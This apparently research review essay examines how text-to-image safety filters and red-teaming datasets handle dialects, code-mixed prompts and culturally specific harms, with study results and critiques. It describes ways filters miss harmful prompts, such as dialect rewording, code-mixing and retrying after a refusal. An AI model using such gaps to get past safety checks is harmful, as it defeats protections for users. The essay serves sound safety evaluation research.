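However, each harm category's share of the unsafe images was a poor guide to its effect. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point increase in unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Languages could differ in the same way, and a model might need much less data to use some than others.

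Friedrich and colleagues also found that 16.6% of the model's images were still unsafe after they removed every training image the classifier flagged, perhaps because the model combined things it had learned from harmless pictures. With the same filtered images, the unsafe share was 14.7% when the encoder was CLIP and 9.6% when it was SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to drop unsafe meanings.

Their results suggest that fine-tuning a model to repair it can make it less safe. They took the model trained on the cleanest data and fine-tuned it on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which four classifiers had judged safe. Its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and they suspect this was because the model became more capable. Kakebayashi and Mori's repair may not have this effect, since it mainly concerns the encoder, but Kakebayashi and Mori didn't measure unsafe output before and after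 the repair.

The same design would work for languages. Researchers could keep the images fixed, vary the share with Indonesian captions, and test each model with both harmful requests and poisoned data. Translating the captions and training the models are both feasible. Derakhshani and colleagues translated the captions of 12 million web images into five languages for NeoBabel, and the 21 main training runs for *No Safe Dose* each took roughly 120 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 2,600 hours in total. Each language mix would need several runs, because average unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% across five models trained on the same filtered data. Researchers would also have to vary the encoder's training data separately from the captions, because the repair in Indonesian and Japanese worked far better on the encoder than on the image generator.

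## The same prompts in five English dialects: how filters treat unfamiliar wording

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested existing prompt filters on the same prompts in Standard American English and five dialects. They then trained their own filter and varied the share of dialect in its training data. This second experiment is a controlled test of training-language share, with English dialects in place of languages.

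### Rewriting 4,616 prompts

The 2,216 harmful prompts came from T2I-RiskyPrompt, the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5.4 wrote the 2,400 harmless ones by expanding captions of ordinary photographs. It then rewrote all 4,616 in African American, Chicano (a variety influenced by Spanish), Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English, which gave 23,080 variants. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten in all five dialects. Its refusals left fewer prompts in the most graphic categories, and explicit pornography had 80 instead of the targeted 200.

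To check that the variants had kept their meaning, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English. OpenAI's moderation service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of cases, and a model trained to compare content judged 98.5% of the pairs equivalent. The rewriting therefore probably didn't make many harmless prompts harmful, or the reverse. The check is a much weaker test of tone, because a formal sentence can turn into slang and come back formal. It also can't show that the dialect is authentic, since even a caricature may translate back perfectly.

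### Three filters, three kinds of error

The three filters work in different ways:

- NSFW-T is a small open classifier. According to Li's model card, *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, it learned from 14,317 Reddit posts to spot text that is "inappropriate and unprofessional".
- LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, such as "murder", and blocks it if it comes too close to any of them. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, built it on top of the image model's own text encoder and trained it on their CoPro prompts, which Bavalatti and colleagues later included in their count.
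- OpenAI's moderation service is the classifier that labelled the images in the Chinese experiment. Kim and colleagues used it on the text of the prompts only.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmful caught | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
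| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English. The rate doubled in African American English, hardly changed in Indian English, and fell by half in Jamaican English. These differences make it hard to describe one "dialect effect", even for a single filter.

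A filter can also flag more prompts, both harmful and harmless. In African American English, NSFW-T flagged 16.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 16.8 points more of the harmless ones, much as it would with a lower threshold. In Chicano English, it got much worse at telling the two apart, flagging only 4.5 points more of the harmful prompts but 28.2 points more of the harmless ones.

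LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, an odd name given that a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. In African American English, LatentGuard also raised about twice as many false alarms. In Chicano English, it caught more harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms. The results show that LatentGuard reacts to changes in wording that don't change the meaning, which is undesirable in a filter even when it happens to help.

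OpenAI's service erred in the other direction. It caught 665 of the 2,216 harmful prompts in standard English, but only about 596 in African American English and 563 in Jamaican English. Even the standard English figure is low, partly because the service and the prompt set define harm differently. The harm categories in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) include sexual content, violence, hate and several others, but none for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. Prompts of those four kinds make up 795 of the harmful prompts. If the service flagged none of them, it caught about 47% of the rest in standard English.

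Dialect can push filters towards both false alarms and missed harms. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that both errors occur because filters judge a message by its vocabulary and form instead of by what it does. A filter that has learned to associate certain forms with abuse will flag them in harmless messages and miss harm that comes in a form it hasn't seen. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, but earlier research supports the part of their argument about false alarms. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all of them classified African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English.

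Some of that bias comes from the people who label the examples. Sabadin and colleagues cite another 2019 study, in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. NSFW-T may well have the same problem, since a dialect can easily seem "unprofessional" to an annotator.

The second half, that the same speakers suffer both errors, has less support. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open text-moderation systems in eleven languages and found only one system where the same language had the worst result on both. The two errors still have to be measured together. OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety, so a fairness test that counted only false alarms would have shown no problem with it in Jamaican English.

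### Dialect, or just unusual text?

The filters may behave erratically on any unusual text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt until CLIP's text encoder placed the misspelled prompt as far from the original as the dialect version. They averaged the results over five sets of typos. If the filters respond only to how unusual the text is, typos should have the same effect as dialect.

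| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Change with dialect (points) | Change with typos (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | African American | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI, harmful | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

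The result is clear for NSFW-T, because typos caused no extra false alarms. It is also clear for LatentGuard on harmful prompts. But typos alone reproduce most of LatentGuard's extra false alarms in African American English. They also reproduce about 60% of the drop in OpenAI's detection rate in Jamaican English, which leaves about two points specific to dialect. Kim and colleagues describe the effect of typos as negligible, which is too strong for these cases.

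Indian English gives some further evidence that strangeness isn't enough. Its harmless prompts were about as far from the originals as the Singaporean ones, yet NSFW-T's false alarms didn't rise. (The harmful prompts in Indian English say little either way, because GPT-5.4 barely changed them.)

However, the control matches the size of the change as measured by CLIP, and LatentGuard is the only one of the three filters known to work on the image model's encoder. Changes of equal size in CLIP may differ in size for NSFW-T.

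A bigger problem is that the rewriting made the prompts more casual, which typos don't do. One harmless prompt describes a boy in midair on a skateboard, in the style of a photo caption. NSFW-T scored it 0.05, and 0.04 with typos. The African American version, in which the boy is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", scored 0.92. Plenty of Americans of every background talk like that. Some of the Chicano examples also have dropped letters and "and stuff" but no visible Spanish influence. Without a control set of the same prompts in casual standard English, the effect of dialect on NSFW-T's scores can't be separated from the effect of informality.

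### What the image generator does with dialect

Kim and colleagues also ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguards, starting each pair from the same random noise. Dialect made little difference to the average ratings that two image classifiers gave the pictures. The first classifier's average for the harmful prompts was 9.6 out of 100 in standard English, and no dialect changed it by more than 1.6 points. Pictures from harmful prompts in Jamaican English resembled the standard English ones least, and a third classifier rated them slightly less unsafe. The model seems to have interpreted that dialect a little less accurately. Otherwise dialect had little effect on the pictures, so most of the differences between dialects arise in the filters.

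This finding depends on how the prompts were rewritten. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in a standard prompt with a dialect word of the same meaning, such as "brinjal" for "eggplant", and had dialect speakers check each pair. On prompts of up to about six words, the match between picture and prompt got 27% worse for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model that seemed unaffected by dialect in the other study. On longer prompts, where the context helps, it got 16% worse. In a small test with three other models, changing only the grammar to that of African American English lowered the match by at most 1.5%, while dialect words lowered it by 23% to 31%.

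So an image model can handle dialect grammar but not dialect vocabulary. The prompts in *Not Safe for All* are long, and the published examples mostly change spelling, grammar and tone, which would explain why the generator handled them so well. A prompt with more dialect words might produce a picture of something else.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the dialect words occur in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The share below is the dialect word's frequency divided by the combined frequency of that word and its standard equivalent, averaged over words with no second meaning in standard English.

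| Dialect | Share of dialect words in LAION-2B | Loss on short prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British | 37% | 9.6% |
| African American | 9% | 20.7% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 27.0% |
| Indian | 3% | 41.3% |
| Chicano | 1% | 34.9% |

The rarer a dialect's words are in the captions, the worse the model understands them, except that one pair of dialects is out of order. With only five dialects, an ordering at least this regular would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The count covers the captions but not the data behind CLIP's text encoder, which is unpublished. The ordering is decent evidence that a dialect's share of the training data affects how well the model understands it, but it doesn't measure safety.

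The effective repair was in the encoder, as it was for poisoning in Indonesian and Japanese. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, retraining the encoder raised the average score on dialect prompts from 57.8 to 77.7, almost the same as for standard English. Retraining the image generator raised it only to 60.9, and having GPT-5 first translate the prompts into standard English gave 64.6. Language models sometimes "correct" dialect words. For example, one changed "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, to "math".

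Kim and colleagues tested two safeguards that work inside the image model instead of checking the prompt beforehand, and dialect affected one of them. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt's embeddings. With harmless standard prompts, it pulled the picture noticeably away from the request 20% of the time. In the five dialects, the rate was 40% to 50%, even in Indian English, which had caused no problems for NSFW-T. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful content during generation, had a rate of about 1% in every variety. These rates are based on drops in CLIP similarity, so they also count pictures that came out badly for other reasons.

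Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and this may not carry over to systems whose encoder is a large language model, which probably recognizes many more dialect words.

### Retraining a filter with more dialect

For the training experiment, Kim and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model, to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They set aside a tenth of the prompts for testing and kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so that recognizing a paraphrase of a training prompt couldn't inflate the test results. The training set always contained about 4,150 prompts, and only the share written in dialect changed. They trained ten filters for each mix.

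The worst group in the table is the one with the lowest accuracy among the 12 combinations of variety and harmfulness. The last column shows how far, on average, a dialect's false alarm rate is from the rate in standard English.

| Standard English in the training data | Dialect prompts (approx.) | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst group | Gap in false alarms (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
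| 100% | 0 | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | 21 | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.24 |
| 99.0% | 42 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.12 |
| 98.5% | 62 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 98.0% | 83 | 99.97% | 99.6% | 0.07 |
| 97.5% | 104 | 99.91% | 99.1% | 0.19 |
| 16.7% (equal shares) | 3,460 | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.00 |

When its training data contained no dialect, the filter was 95% accurate overall but only 68% accurate in the worst group. The gap came entirely from false alarms on harmless prompts, and the filter caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts in every variety. Training on equal shares of each variety closed the gap completely, and training on data with 1% dialect nearly closed it.

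This is controlled evidence that the mix of language varieties in training data changes a filter's errors, because the researchers changed little besides the mix. Results varied a lot between runs at the extreme mixes, but the difference between 0% and 1% dialect is far too large to be chance.

Surprisingly, about 42 dialect prompts, or roughly eight per dialect, were enough to correct the filter, probably because the test was too easy. GPT-5.4 had written the harmless prompts as lists of keywords full of camera terms, while the harmful ones came from a benchmark that reads more like ordinary prose. A filter could classify nearly every prompt correctly by treating terms like "35mm lens" as a sign that the prompt is harmless. It would then make mistakes when the dialect version turned a keyword list into a chatty sentence, and a few examples could correct this. This would also explain why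 the errors were all false alarms. Kim and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to real differences between safe and unsafe content, but they checked only for duplicated text and not for this difference in style. A filter might need far more dialect prompts in a harder test.

They also tried to get more out of scarce dialect data, using a training set that was 99.5% standard English. Drawing equally from all 12 groups in each training step reduced the gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. Also training the filter to do well on the group it handled worst reduced the gap to 2.93. They conclude that balanced sampling accounts for most of the improvement. But the gap varied by five to seven points between runs, and with ten runs per method, a drop from 5.24 to 3.00 could easily be due to chance.

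The experiment varied the filter's own training examples, while DistilBERT's pre-training and the image model stayed the same. We therefore can't conclude that more dialect in the pre-training data of either model would make image generation safer. The experiment also doesn't prove Kim and colleagues' suggestion that a lack of dialect causes the errors of existing filters. NSFW-T learned from Reddit posts, and nobody has published how many of those are in dialect. Its errors are also of a different kind, since in African American English it flagged more of the harmful prompts too.

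Pre-training data contains very little dialect, and filters are one reason. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of text used to train language models, and a classifier identified African American English in as little as 0.007% of the documents. The true shares are probably lower, because native speakers who checked samples from one collection found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The team also tested 16 of the automatic filters that developers use to clean such collections, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. Filters that wrongly remove dialect can therefore reduce its share of the data used to train the next model.

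### Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic

Kim and colleagues repeated part of the test in German and Arabic, using only OpenAI's service because the other two filters handle only English. The service caught 31.9% of the harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False alarms stayed below half a percent throughout.

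Detection was about as good in Standard German as in English, so a multilingual test that used only standard languages would have found no problem with German. Detection dropped more in Bavarian than in any of the English dialects. But this test had no typo control, and Bavarian has no standard spelling, so some of the drop may come from words that look misspelled. OpenAI reports that its latest update improved accuracy in forty languages, but it gives no figures for any of them and doesn't mention dialects.

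### Would real speakers write these prompts?

No native speaker checked any of the 23,080 variants, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that the variants represent how anyone writes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared text by three language models with interviews and tweets by African Americans, and found that the models used some dialect features much more or less often than people did. In imitations of the interviews, Google's Gemma 2 used "ain't" three times as often as the real speakers, and GPT-4o-mini almost never used it. Meta's Llama 3 used the habitual "be", as in "he be doing too much", only 14% as often as people did. GPT-5.4 is much newer and had examples to follow, so it may do better.

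If GPT-5.4 exaggerated the slang, real speakers would trigger fewer false alarms than the study suggests. Filters would also miss more of their harmful prompts than the study suggests if GPT-5.4 left out dialect words that the filters don't know. We don't know how many people write image prompts in dialect.

Checking would not be expensive. Two dialect speakers had to approve every pair of prompts in *DialectGen*, and they rejected 36% of what GPT-4o and the word lists had produced. Zhou and colleagues paid $327.60 to have 6,552 prompts checked. At that rate, checking all 23,080 variants would cost about $1,150, though longer prompts take more time to read and reviewers should be paid more to read harmful ones.

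## Prompts written in Ghana, Nigeria and India: mixed languages and locally defined harm

Unlike the dialect prompts of Kim and colleagues, the prompts in *Going PLACES* were written by people, in this case students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The students could use any language or mixture of languages, and they decided which of the resulting images were harmful. Rastogi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, published the dataset, PLACES, in 2026. It contains 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image, from 524 identified contributors.

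A translated English test would contain little code-mixing and would keep its authors' idea of harm.

### How the students worked

The partners were the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria, and two Indian institutions, St. Joseph Engineering College in Karnataka and Lovely Professional University in Punjab. Each could recruit up to 200 students for 12 weeks, with up to 15 faculty members as supervisors.

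After workshops on AI safety, the students typed prompts into a web page that returned 12 images from a pool of seven models. They submitted any image they found harmful, along with its prompt, and answered four questions, including what kind of harm it showed and which group it targeted. Supervisors gave daily feedback and checked the submissions. The researchers reviewed new prompts every week and encouraged the students to draw on their own surroundings and everyday language. The work was unpleasant enough that about 39% of the students in Punjab used the counsellor the project paid for.

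The true number of contributors is higher than 524, because 58% of the records from Karnataka have no contributor ID. All contributors were students, so they were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than their neighbours. The regional labels show where they study, which isn't always where they come from. Two of the three sample prompts from Punjab are about Jharkhand and Bihar, states in eastern India.

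PLACES can't give an attack success rate, because it contains only prompts that led to an image a student found harmful. The seven models, which include four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Google's Imagen, are also outdated.

### Compared with an online challenge

*Adversarial Nibbler* used the same kind of web page but was open to anyone. In its first round, in 2023, 88 people submitted prompts. Website statistics suggest that 57.5% of participants were in North America, about 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and almost none in Africa. One participant supplied 566 of the roughly 1,518 pairs, about 37%.

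The organizers then ran a second round in sub-Saharan Africa, with events in Ghana and Nigeria. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the round's 111 participants came from the region. But only 127 of the 3,716 prompts (3.4%) used African languages, although the organizers had made native-language prompts one of the themes. The students who wrote PLACES received all their instructions in English, which may have nudged them towards English too.

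Rastogi and colleagues compared PLACES with a set from the online challenge that is about twice as large as the first round:

| | Online challenge | PLACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-image pairs | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| Identified contributors | 104 | 524 |
| Languages detected | 21 | 25 to 55 per region |
| Prompts that mix languages | 42.2% | 20% |
| Prompts with a culture-specific reference | 74% | 58% |

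The last two rows are surprising because a challenge with mostly North American and Asian participants seems to have produced twice the share of code-mixed prompts and more references to particular cultures.

Artists' names may explain both. People often add a name to a prompt to get that artist's style, and in the first round, "Rutkowski", "Mucha" and "Vallejo" were among the words most typical of prompts for sexual images. A language detector could easily classify such names as Polish, Czech or Spanish, and they would also count as cultural references. In support of this explanation, art was an especially common kind of reference in the online challenge, whereas the students referred more often to food, places, rituals and social life. Rastogi and colleagues also found that a large group of prompts unlike anything in PLACES came mostly from one person. The 42.2% may therefore reflect one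 contributor's preferred illustrators more than everyday mixing of languages.

The number of languages in PLACES is doubtful too. After the team removed languages that people in the regions were unlikely to speak, Japanese and Indonesian were still among the eleven it analysed. Both are unlikely in Kano or Mangalore, and the detector probably mislabelled names and misspellings, as seems to have happened with Swahili in the count of eight English datasets. Each regional set also has about twice as many prompts as the online one, so the detector had more chances both to find rare languages and to report languages that weren't there.

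Some prompts do mix languages. In an otherwise English sentence, one student asked for a group of "dabbobi", the Hausa word for animals, on a ranch in Kano State. The figures are too noisy to show how common such sentences are.

### The same prompts, mixed and in English

To test how filters handle code-mixed prompts, Rastogi and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts into English, then ran both versions through two filters. ShieldGemma, which Google built on its Gemma language model, judges whether a prompt is harmful. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from the Chinese experiment, is mainly meant for moderating online comments.

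| Mixed version | English version | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English but missed 39% of those when they were written in mixed languages (2.13% of all prompts). Perspective API flagged 20.93% in English and missed 25% of those in their mixed versions (5.27% of all prompts). Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed prompts can get around filters that would have caught the English versions.

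That is true of individual prompts, but both filters made the reverse change nearly as often. ShieldGemma passed the English versions of 32% of the prompts it flagged when mixed (1.57 of 4.90 points), and Perspective API passed 24% (4.97 of 20.63). By the reasoning behind the 39%, translating a mixed prompt into English would also be a way around the filter.

The overall flag rates therefore hardly differ:

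| Filter | Flagged in English | Flagged when mixed | Difference (points) | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma | 5.46% | 4.90% | 0.56 | 3.70% |
| Perspective API | 20.93% | 20.63% | 0.30 | 10.24% |

Code-mixing does not appear to be a general way to get past the filters, which flag mixed prompts at close to the same rate as other prompts. About a fifth of the prompts in PLACES, roughly 4,100, are code-mixed. If the test used all of them, the difference in the number flagged is about 23 prompts for ShieldGemma and 12 for Perspective API. If code-mixing had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time for ShieldGemma and 55% of the time for Perspective API.

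The table does show that both filters are inconsistent. They gave different results for the two versions of about 150 and 420 prompts respectively, although the versions were supposed to mean the same thing. In one case, a filter flagged a request for a man holding "igiya" but passed the same request with the English word, "rope". That looks like a false alarm caused by an unfamiliar word. In another, a filter passed a prompt about pork in a "masjid" but flagged it with the word "mosque". The filters in the dialect experiment also erred in both directions.

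Inconsistent refusals are a weakness even when the differences average out. Some people will have ordinary requests refused because of one Hausa word, and someone whose harmful request fails can reword it and try again.

The filters could also be less accurate on mixed prompts even though the flag rate is nearly the same. This would happen, for example, if every flag they dropped was correct and every flag they added was a false alarm. The table can't rule this out, because nobody labelled which prompts deserved a flag. Many of the flags may be mistakes in either version, since the workshops had steered students towards prompts that look harmless as text. People who speak the languages could check this by reading the few hundred prompts whose verdict changed.

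### What the translation may have added

Google Translate translated the foreign words piece by piece, which is how errors like "shop" for "tent" got into the noun benchmark. If it mistranslated a word, the two versions differed in meaning, and a good filter might have correctly classified them differently. It could also have produced odd English, which by itself affects some filters. Mistranslations can make a sentence sound more or less harmful, so they would change classifications in both directions, much like the changes in the table.

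The detector's mistakes probably had the opposite effect, making the filters look more consistent than they are on sentences that really mix languages. If the detector mistook a place name or the name of a dish for a foreign word, the translator would often have left it unchanged, so the two versions of the sentence would have been identical.

The experiment also lacks a baseline for ordinary rewording. Perspective API might classify 10% of these prompts differently if a few English words were replaced with synonyms. Kim and colleagues used typos as a control for a similar reason. Without such a control, the results can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from mixing languages.

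Breaking the existing data down by language would also help. The list of languages in Perspective API's *How it Works* includes Hindi and "Hinglish", a mixture of Hindi and English, but not Hausa, Yoruba, Kannada or Punjabi. If training on a language makes the filter more consistent, its decisions should have changed less often on prompts with Hindi words than on prompts with Hausa words.

### Harms without a category

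The submission form offered four kinds of harm: sexual images, violent images, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. Students who wanted to report something else could choose "other" and explain. About 15% of the pairs include a written comment on the harm or the method used. Almost none of these comments came from Nigeria, so the analysis covers only Ghana and the two Indian regions.

Many comments describe breaches of local norms:

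- Students in India objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple, which they said violated its purity.
- A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands with an elderly person. The student had expected the child to touch the elder's feet.
- Students in Ghana reported a picture of fishermen from the Ga, an ethnic group there, at work on a Tuesday, when custom forbids them to fish.

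Most outsiders would not see any of these as harmful, and none fits the four categories. The same is true of a picture of a cat's eye, which participants in Nigeria reported because cats are associated with witchcraft there. Aroyo and Smith-Loud had already described this example in their account of the second round.

The examples differ in whether the prompt or the model introduced the offence. The student's prompt about the Ga fishermen named the day, and the model followed it. The model added the handshake in response to a prompt asking for respect. A model with better information about local customs could leave out the handshake without refusing the request, but it could avoid the image of the fishermen only by refusing or altering a prompt that might come from a journalist writing about the custom.

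Some of the reported harms are also disputed. One student reported a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, a scene that other people in the same city might find touching. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to such requests. A filter that blocked everything anyone had reported would also block many harmless pictures of religious life.

The most common complaint in the comments was that the models couldn't draw something of local importance. The Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional string instrument. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana) produced a white man operating on a sheep. A translated safety test would treat these images as comprehension failures and count them as safe, but the students saw them as harm because they erased or ridiculed something the students cared about.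 Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, though better drawing won't help them identify which acts a community finds offensive.

Nobody knows how common each kind of harm is. A language model sorted the comments into 60 groups per region, with at most ten prompts in each, and two researchers then worked out the themes. This is a reasonable way to discover new kinds of harm, but it can't be used to count them, and the model may have missed unfamiliar themes.

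### Who confirms that an image is harmful

In the first round of the online challenge, five professional raters checked every submission, out of a pool of 14. They mostly agreed with the participants about sexual images and hardly ever about stereotypes:

| Kind of harm | Participants' count | At least three of five raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
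| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The participants may have exaggerated, because they were competing on a leaderboard. But *Adversarial Nibbler* suggests that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and notes that its raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A test that keeps only the harms that most such raters confirm will lose nearly all of the stereotypes, whatever language the prompts are in.

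PLACES instead relied on local supervisors, who were far more likely to know the relevant customs but weren't independent. Their universities had agreed to deliver about 5,000 prompts each, and the students in Ghana and Nigeria were paid per prompt, so everyone involved had some reason to accept doubtful cases.

ShieldGemma 2, an image filter for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, agreed with the students about as poorly as the professional raters did. It passed 55.5% of the images in PLACES, 49% of those that students had labelled violent, and 85% of those they had labelled sexual. The high pass rate for sexual images may partly reflect stricter local standards. One student objected to the "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella.

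### CuRSE-Bench: local meanings in English prompts

In PLACES, language and local knowledge vary together because the same students supplied both. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language fixed by using only English prompts. It tests whether a safety judge misses harm that only people who know a particular culture would recognize.

A language model wrote 10,709 prompts from a list of 1,452 symbols, gestures and practices that have a harmful meaning in one region, each documented by at least two independent sources. The prompts describe everyday scenes that should look innocent to outsiders. One describes a man in a bright green cap beside his wife and her colleague. In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. Another 2,648 control prompts describe harms that anyone can recognize, such as a hidden camera in a changing room.

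The benchmark covers East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. It has no region for sub-Saharan Africa, so India is the only country it shares with PLACES.

The seven judges were all the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions. Six were each told to play an anthropologist from one of the regions and given a paragraph about that region's history, religion and taboos. The seventh received no cultural background. Each judge read a description of the scene, without seeing an image, and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene showed a named kind of harm, such as mockery or religious offence.

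| Prompts | Judge for the right region | Judge without background | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | 0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The gap on the controls is almost zero, so the regional judges weren't just harsher about everything. On the culture-specific prompts, the gap was still 0.80 when the team averaged prompts with the same hidden meaning, so counting many similar prompts separately doesn't explain it. About a third of these prompts involve a symbol or theme named in the regional judge's instructions, and leaving those out reduced the gap to 0.63.

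### A cultural gap, not a language gap

Every judge read the same English text, so a difference in language can't have caused the gap. The results by region also argue against an explanation based on the language of the training data:

| Region | Prompts | Gap | Volunteers who checked prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 1,553 | 1.25 | 3 (United States) |
| East Asia | 1,690 | 0.95 | 7 (China, Korea) |
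| Middle East | 1,533 | 0.95 | 3 (Egypt, United Arab Emirates) |
| South Asia | 1,988 | 0.73 | 8 (India, Bangladesh, Indonesia) |
| South America | 1,893 | 0.63 | 2 (Brazil, Argentina) |
| Europe | 2,052 | 0.55 | 3 (Germany, Poland) |

North America had the largest gap, although it should have had one of the smallest if judges missed harm because they had seen too little text from a region. Jang and colleagues attribute this to obscure numbers and symbols that American extremists use. These codes are meant to be hard to spot, so more English training text may not help much.

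The gap might be larger in other languages, because a judge that reads the same scene in Hindi or Arabic has to interpret both the language and the symbol. Nobody seems to have compared the same hidden meanings in English and the local language, though translating part of the benchmark would be enough.

### What the simulated judges measure

The judge without background rated the culture-specific prompts 6.92 on average, slightly higher than the controls, which is surprising if outsiders can't see these harms. One reason is that the question names the kind of harm. If the question is how strongly a picture of a man in a green cap shows mockery, a judge may infer that something is wrong. Jang and colleagues point out that this clue makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. Another likely reason is that the judge model learned about many of these symbols in training, even though its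 instructions don't explain them.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers word the instructions. In a small pilot, the gap went from 0.59 to −0.10 on the same prompts when they told all the judges to consider coded and culture-specific harm and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The judge without background apparently needed little more than a reminder to look for hidden meanings. Developers could add such a reminder to a filter's instructions, although it might also cause more false alarms.

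The regional judges' instructions already contained such a reminder, so the main comparison mixes the effect of knowledge with the effect of being told to look. To separate the two, the team changed only the background knowledge in the East Asian judge's instructions. The judge scored the East Asian prompts 7.67 with knowledge of its own region, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with knowledge of Europe.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from knowledge, since the wrong knowledge made the judge worse than no knowledge. But the right knowledge added only 0.22 points, compared with a gap of 0.95 for East Asia in the main test. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests gave the same judge somewhat different scores, but they suggest that most of the gap came from the rest of the instructions. Telling the model that it is an expert on East Asia may be enough to make it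 use knowledge it already has.

The team repeated the East Asian part with eight other models. Seven showed a clear gap, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen3.5, but it was less selective. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was 0.25 on the controls and 0.58 on the culture-specific prompts, so general harshness accounted for over two fifths of the gap on the culture-specific prompts.

### What people checked

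Two student researchers per region, including at least one native speaker of a language from that region, judged every entry on the original list. Their agreement was good (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Twenty-six unpaid volunteers from 12 countries helped with the finished prompts, and at least one native speaker confirmed that each prompt was harmful in its region.

This makes it unlikely that the language model invented the harms, but only a few people checked the prompts for each large region. Two volunteers checked all 1,893 South American prompts. The European prompts include a two-finger gesture that is an insult in Britain, but the volunteers for Europe came from Germany and Poland. The volunteers also knew beforehand that the material was meant to be offensive, which may have made them more willing to agree that it was.

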